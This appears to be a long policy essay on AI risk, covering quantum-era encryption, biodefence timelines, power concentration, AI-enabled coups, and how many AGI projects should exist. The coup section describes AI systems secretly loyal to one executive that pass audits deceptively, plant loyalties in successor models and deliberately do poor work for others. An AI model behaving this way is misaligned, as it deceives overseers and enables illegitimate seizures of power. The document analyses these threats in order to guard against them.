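Switching to new encryption could take years. In 2022 the White House set a 2035 target for moving government systems to encryption that resists quantum computers. A model only months behind the frontier might rediscover the same weaknesses long before then. Switching also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already stored and can decrypt later.

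The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point in her December 2026 essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, stopping the research mainly leaves defenders less informed. Her argument still allows researchers to delay publishing an attack. Even six months could help banks and governments replace their most important systems, as long as they know they need to hurry.

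Anthropic handled a different discovery more openly. On November 30 it published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which underlie several newer encryption systems. An expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break the American standards but expected it to improve. Publishing the attack let cryptographers study it while the standards still held, but publishing one that already breaks a system in use would immediately help attackers.

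### Protection that people have to manufacture

Defenders can copy a software patch as easily as attackers copy a model. Once one programmer has written the patch, millions of computers can install it within hours at almost no cost. But protection against a disease usually needs factories, trials and people to deliver it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genome, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days of those 11 months.

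Biological defence would not be ready in time if work on it started only when a dangerous capability appeared at the frontier. Eleven months of preparation for just one disease is longer than the longest preparation window measured for hacking. AISI warns that its hacking measurements don't apply to other abilities, so the window for biology could be longer or shorter.

Toner thought this window had already opened in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping beginners create known biological threats. If open models lagged as far behind in biology as they have in hacking, they would have reached the same level before the end of that year, too soon for governments to have built new vaccine factories.

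Attackers need physical materials too, and some defences exploit this. Toner suggests that companies making DNA to order should screen requests for dangerous sequences. They could adopt screening much faster than a country can build a factory, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future research, and it is unclear whether the later stage they are optimistic about would ever arrive for these attacks. It depends on defenders being able to block every route of attack. Software has a finite number of flaws, but an attacker can get around a vaccine against one disease by choosing another. Toner therefore favours measures that work against many diseases, such as broad antiviral drugs, better monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. A good mask can stop a new airborne virus, but a government has to buy masks before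 it knows whether it will need them.

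## Many holders or one: weighing the two dangers

Where defence can't keep up, governments and companies can still try to limit how many actors hold the most dangerous AI. Having fewer holders reduces misuse and leaves fewer rivals to race against, but it also gives each remaining holder more power over everyone else. In the extreme case, called power concentration, one person, group or state controls decisive capabilities and nobody can effectively check how it uses them.

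This danger exists even if the AI does exactly what its operators want. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. The most detailed explanation so far concerns coups.

### How a small group could seize power

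Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, but rarely in mature democracies. A coup needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders, and workers who keep the economy going. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need by doing all these people's work. They describe three ways it could help a small group take power.

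In the simplest case, AI systems are openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first. As commander-in-chief, the head of state has a legitimate claim to be obeyed, and a war scare pushes the army to deploy the robots quickly. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots may obey where human soldiers would have refused. The robots needn't make up the whole army for a coup to succeed, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

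Loyalty can also be hidden. An executive at an AI company could replace engineers with obedient AI systems and order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the army would buy systems that those successors had designed. Careful tests at purchase might come too late, because the systems could already be trying to pass them. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect. An auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the developer's may not detect more sophisticated deception.

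A third route, exclusive access to decisive capabilities, works even if the government and army use little AI. If only a few people have AI that is far better than any human at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, they could secretly build drones or outmanoeuvre their opponents in an ordinary struggle for power. Company leaders could demand unmonitored access, citing security or productivity. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees need access to the best models, so fewer people could notice misuse.

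These routes reinforce one another. Openly loyal systems can insert hidden loyalties into their successors, and exclusive access makes those loyalties harder to find. Secretly loyal systems can do poor work for everyone except their real master, which gives that person better AI than anyone else.

Hidden loyalties in AI models would be harder to detect if there were only a single project. No outside developer would know enough to examine the project's models, and its own AI couldn't be trusted to do so, since it might share the hidden loyalty. If several developers were at a similar level, one company's systems could monitor another's. But competing companies offer less protection against a head of state who can give orders to all of them.

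Takeoff speed affects the routes differently. A fast takeoff makes exclusive access more dangerous, because the few months between a model's first use inside a company and its release can create an enormous capability gap. Loyal systems are most useful for a coup once governments and armies have adopted AI, and a slow takeoff gives these institutions more time to do so before the most powerful systems exist. But it also gives legislatures more time to write rules. The evidence for all three routes comes from scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, so nobody can give a reliable probability for any of them.

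An AI-backed regime could also be unusually hard to remove. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, argues that strikes are useless when nobody needs human workers. AI could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, warns that voting, consumer choice and withholding labour may all become weaker checks on power.

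Such a future might still be comfortable, because a completely secure ruler would have less reason to repress people and AI might produce enough wealth for everyone to live well. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this very convincing, because the same ruler would have no practical reason to keep serving other people's interests. But the possibility matters when comparing a dictatorship with a disaster that leaves no survivors.

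### One Western project or several

In their 2024 analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson asked whether Western countries should merge their AGI work into one project. They counted several companies under strict regulation as several projects. They compared the options' effects on racing, power and security.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them, but the benefit might be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the project could still compete. Without a merger, regulation could restrain the companies, and competition could push them to be safer. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because bureaucracy and less innovation might cancel the gain from pooling chips. China might also merge its own projects, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan.

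The effect on power is clearer. Companies that compete for customers have to sell better AI sooner and at lower prices, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also be closer to the government, since a president has limited attention and can direct one project more easily than five. Its founders could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But officials could later reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

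A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have as many people and buildings to protect as the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would try harder to steal them.

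They tentatively oppose a merger because of the danger of concentrated power. They had seen no convincing plan for stopping the merged project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

Hadshar and Davidson assumed that governments could feasibly regulate the race between Western companies. In 2026 the leading companies called for a slower pace, and customers sued them for allegedly agreeing on one, which suggests that restraint among separate companies is harder to arrange than the two expected. They also assumed that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, lower than many others think, and did not model how this danger compares with that of concentrated power. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

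Hadshar and Davidson argue that rising costs may reduce the number of projects but still leave more than one, so they disagree with people who think the question is moot because only one project will remain. If AGI costs $1 trillion to develop and earns $2.5 trillion, two companies could each develop it, split the income equally and still make a profit.

The choice had become a public controversy by 2026. In June, Adam Thierer argued against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution brings calls for it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued, in effect, that such a dangerous technology can't be left to oligarchs. But nationalisation would transfer power from company owners to officials who already control an army.

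### The case for fewer projects

Critics of Hadshar and Davidson's verdict reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest, because a thief needs just one set of weights. Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of robbing a merged project. If the thief instead splits their effort among three companies and has a 15% chance with each, the chance of at least one theft is 39%. Strong government protection could reverse the result by cutting the chance to 10% for each company, which would lower the total to 27%.

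This reply also points to a problem with relying on rivals to check one another. They can do this only if their models are about equally capable, but then the worst-protected model is nearly as valuable to a thief as the most capable one. If the models differ widely in capability, the theft matters less, but the rivals are also less able to check one another.

More projects also mean more gambles, because each one may build an AI that its developers can't control. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of solving this problem. Whether five projects are better than one depends on what a single success or failure can do:

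| What decides the outcome | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough to save everyone | 40% | 92% |
| One failure is enough to ruin everyone | 40% | 1% |

The figures are the chances of a good outcome. One success could be enough to secure that outcome if the developer shared its method or used its AI to test and contain other systems. This is more plausible while AI is still fairly weak and others have time to copy the method. Once an uncontrolled AI can design a weapon that nobody can stop, a single failure could lead to a bad outcome. Real projects use similar techniques and would often succeed or fail together, which would bring the two results for five projects closer to 40%.

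Cheap weapons of mass destruction would further strengthen the case for concentration. If widely available AI could design many such weapons, defenders would have to prepare for all of them. Threats would not deter people who wanted mass death, and controlling the materials might require inspecting every laboratory in the world. Restricting the AI itself could then be easier. Somebody would have to find and stop unapproved training runs, and there would be more of this work as training became cheaper. Whoever did it would need AI at least as strong as the offenders' AI.

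This is a good argument for a powerful enforcer if attack comes to take far fewer resources than defence. It doesn't show that the enforcer must be the only developer, or that one person should control it. A democratic state has far more force than any of its citizens, and courts and elections limit how it uses that force. But those limits depend partly on police and soldiers who can refuse illegal orders, and AI could replace them.

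### How many holders are as dangerous as one

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a single holder has a 5% chance of disastrously abusing its power, while each of n independent holders has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster over the same period. If the disasters are equally bad, the two dangers are equal when:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n = 0.05

The answer is about 10 holders. With fewer, spreading the capability is safer than giving it to one holder, and with more, it is more dangerous. If a misuse disaster is only a tenth as bad as an abuse of power, its chance has to reach 50% before the dangers are equal, which takes about 138 holders. In general:

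break-even number = ln(1 − q/s) / ln(1 − p)

q is the chance that a single holder abuses its power, p is the chance that any given one of many holders causes a disaster, and s is how bad that disaster is compared with the abuse. The starting assumptions vary across the table.

| Change | Break-even number of holders |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Misuse is a tenth as bad as abuse of power | 138 |
| Better defence cuts each holder's risk to 0.05% | 103 |
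| Both of the changes above | 1,386 |
| A single holder has a 20% chance of abusing its power | 45 |
| A single holder has a 1% chance of abusing its power | 2 |
| Misuse is ten times as bad as abuse of power | 1 |

Whether people can recover from a disaster affects how bad it is. Suppose a dictatorship and a misuse disaster do equal harm in each year that they last. If society recovers from the misuse in 10 years but the dictatorship lasts 100, misuse is a tenth as bad and the break-even number is 138. If people overthrow the dictator after 10 years but the effects of the misuse last 100, the break-even number is 1, so even a second holder makes the world more dangerous. Much of the disagreement arises because both an engineered plague and an AI-backed dictatorship could be permanent.

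The length of the takeoff matters if one danger recurs every year and the other does not. If the 5% and 0.5% chances both apply every year, the break-even number stays at 10 however long the takeoff lasts. But a single holder might seize power in the first year or not at all, while many holders would risk an accident or misuse every year. Over ten years, the break-even number would then fall from 10 to 1.

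These numbers are not estimates. The formula counts only whether at least one disaster happens, although several smaller ones could do more harm together. If we count every disaster, and each is a tenth as bad as abuse of power, the break-even number is 100 instead of 138. The formula also ignores racing, which could increase each holder's risk as soon as there are two.

The comparison also assumes that the danger of abuse disappears when a second holder arrives. It would be more realistic to suppose that each new holder reduces it. If the danger falls in proportion to the number of holders, then:

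total risk ≈ q/n + n × p × s

The total risk is lowest when n is the square root of q/(p × s). With the starting numbers, the safest number of holders is about three, with a risk of 3.2%, compared with 5.5% for either one or ten. If misuse is a tenth as bad, the safest number is ten. Nobody knows how quickly the danger of abuse falls as holders are added, and a few companies could conspire or obey the same president. But if the first few rivals provide most of the protection, the safest number for a very dangerous capability is probably above one and far below the thousands who could download an open-weight model. For a harmless capability, p is so small that everyone can have it.

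### Arrangements between the extremes

One option is to keep a few separate developers and supervise them all. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that developers could be required to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model. This would reduce racing while leaving several groups with the expertise to expose one another's abuses. Governments could also buy military AI from several developers, so that one company's secretly loyal systems would not be enough for a coup.

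Supervision can begin before a complete system is in place. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists five proposals for governing AI that appeared within a month, including evaluators embedded in companies and a strategy for Europe. It warns that debate stalls when people try to settle every detail, and recommends starting with a step small enough to take immediately. Embedding evaluators could be such a step, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised them access.

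But supervisors can become dangerous too. Oversight that stops a company from seizing power may make it easier for officials to do so, as 80,000 Hours notes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that powerful people, or AI itself, could capture a central oversight system and disable it or use it as a weapon. Dividing oversight among many bodies makes capture harder, but the expert study found that when many bodies share responsibility, it can happen that none of them takes it. One country's supervisors also can't do much about the misuse of open-weight models from another country.

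### Services without weights

Developers could also sell access to their models widely without releasing the weights. More people could then use strong AI to compete with the developer, check its claims or defend themselves, and the developer could still block customers who misused it. This reduces the danger of exclusive access while avoiding the release of weights that can't be recalled. It does not stop all misuse, because criminals can open fake accounts, and competitors can distil the model by training their own on its answers.

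It also leaves the developer in charge of who gets access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a shared research organisation with enough resources to compete, rather than openness at all costs. Such an organisation would let independent researchers work at the frontier, but it would also add to the number of holders that need to be secured.

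Governments could instead require the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest making the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as its best. This rule would limit the capability gap directly, whatever the speed of takeoff. A tenfold difference is about 20 months of progress if effective compute doubles every six months, but little more than three months if it doubles every month. The rule would make a decisive strategic advantage less likely, but it would also bring rivals closer to the leader and give thieves more places to steal weights from.

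### Access by capability

A developer doesn't have to treat all capabilities alike. Davidson and colleagues propose different rules according to what each one could do:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then more users |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
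| Political and strategic advice | The public if possible, otherwise all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |

The scheme limits misuse of the most dangerous capabilities without letting one person monopolise them. For example, sharing AI research capabilities with auditors helps them find hidden loyalties, and giving every party the same strategic advice stops a president from having a private advantage. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview only to selected defenders was similar to the scheme's rule for hacking.

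The scheme is harder to apply if one model has all these capabilities, because the developer must then rely on safeguards to separate them. Somebody also has to decide who belongs in each group. As with Mythos Preview, tiered access gives defenders time only until another developer releases a similar model without the restrictions.

### A joint project between countries

If a takeoff is fast enough, the first AGI project may gain power over the whole world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how this could happen. The project's board would decide its AI's goals, and the AI would rapidly improve itself. Unless other countries acted quickly, the project could then disarm them or prevent them from building similar systems. The project would in effect be a world government, even if nobody had planned one.

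MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely to reach this position than a government, because its own government could take it over first. If the danger is real, they would prefer a project run by a coalition of democracies, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. They would also make the arrangement temporary, because people could design a better one later, with more time to think and AGI to help.

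They don't favour giving every country an equal say. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. They would also fix each country's share of the votes so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps including digital ones. They hold these views weakly, and the views concern one possible future, in which most of the world would have no vote.

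MacAskill gives a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. But releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

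Other parts of the plan are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty.

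The model for this plan is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents it as proof that countries can jointly develop a strategically important technology. The comparison supports the claim that such an organisation can work, but it gives much less evidence about whether members would keep to their agreement if one of them could use the technology to dominate the rest.

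A joint project would reduce racing among its members and make it harder for any one government to seize control. But it might be slower than an American project and involve more people who could leak secrets. If China stayed out, the project would still be in a race with China. MacAskill tentatively considers it the best feasible option, but worries about concentrated power and poor decisions. The case for a joint project is strongest if takeoff is fast. If takeoff is slow, competitors may catch up before the first project can rule anyone, so a monopoly would create some of the risk of a power grab that the joint project is meant to control.

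The project might not need a monopoly on all AI development. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to limit only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and let companies keep developing helpful ones such as forecasting. This would leave more power outside the project and give companies less reason to oppose it. But it would work only if developers could separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones, and the proposal's author is unsure they could.

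### Divided control inside one project

If a government creates a single project, it can still divide authority within it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how an American project could limit the risks, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Both senior leaders and technical staff could order an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every stage, so that the people managing the risks would not be the only ones assessing them.

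Warnings would also have to reach people who could act on them. Staff would report at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability. They could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each objection, not just record it. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the 1959 system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

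Other measures are aimed more directly at coups. Davidson and colleagues would have different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. The project would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone who later altered the weights could be caught. It could limit its power over the economy by training the basic models and leaving several companies to adapt and sell them.

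A project like this would avoid a race between Western companies and leave only one set of the best model weights to protect. Its internal checks would make abuse harder, but they would depend on leaders who might want to remove them. For example, Congress could pass a law protecting the board from a president's orders, but that law would not stop a president who ignored it and could use AI to replace officials who objected. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the checks in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while leaders still need people to carry out their orders.
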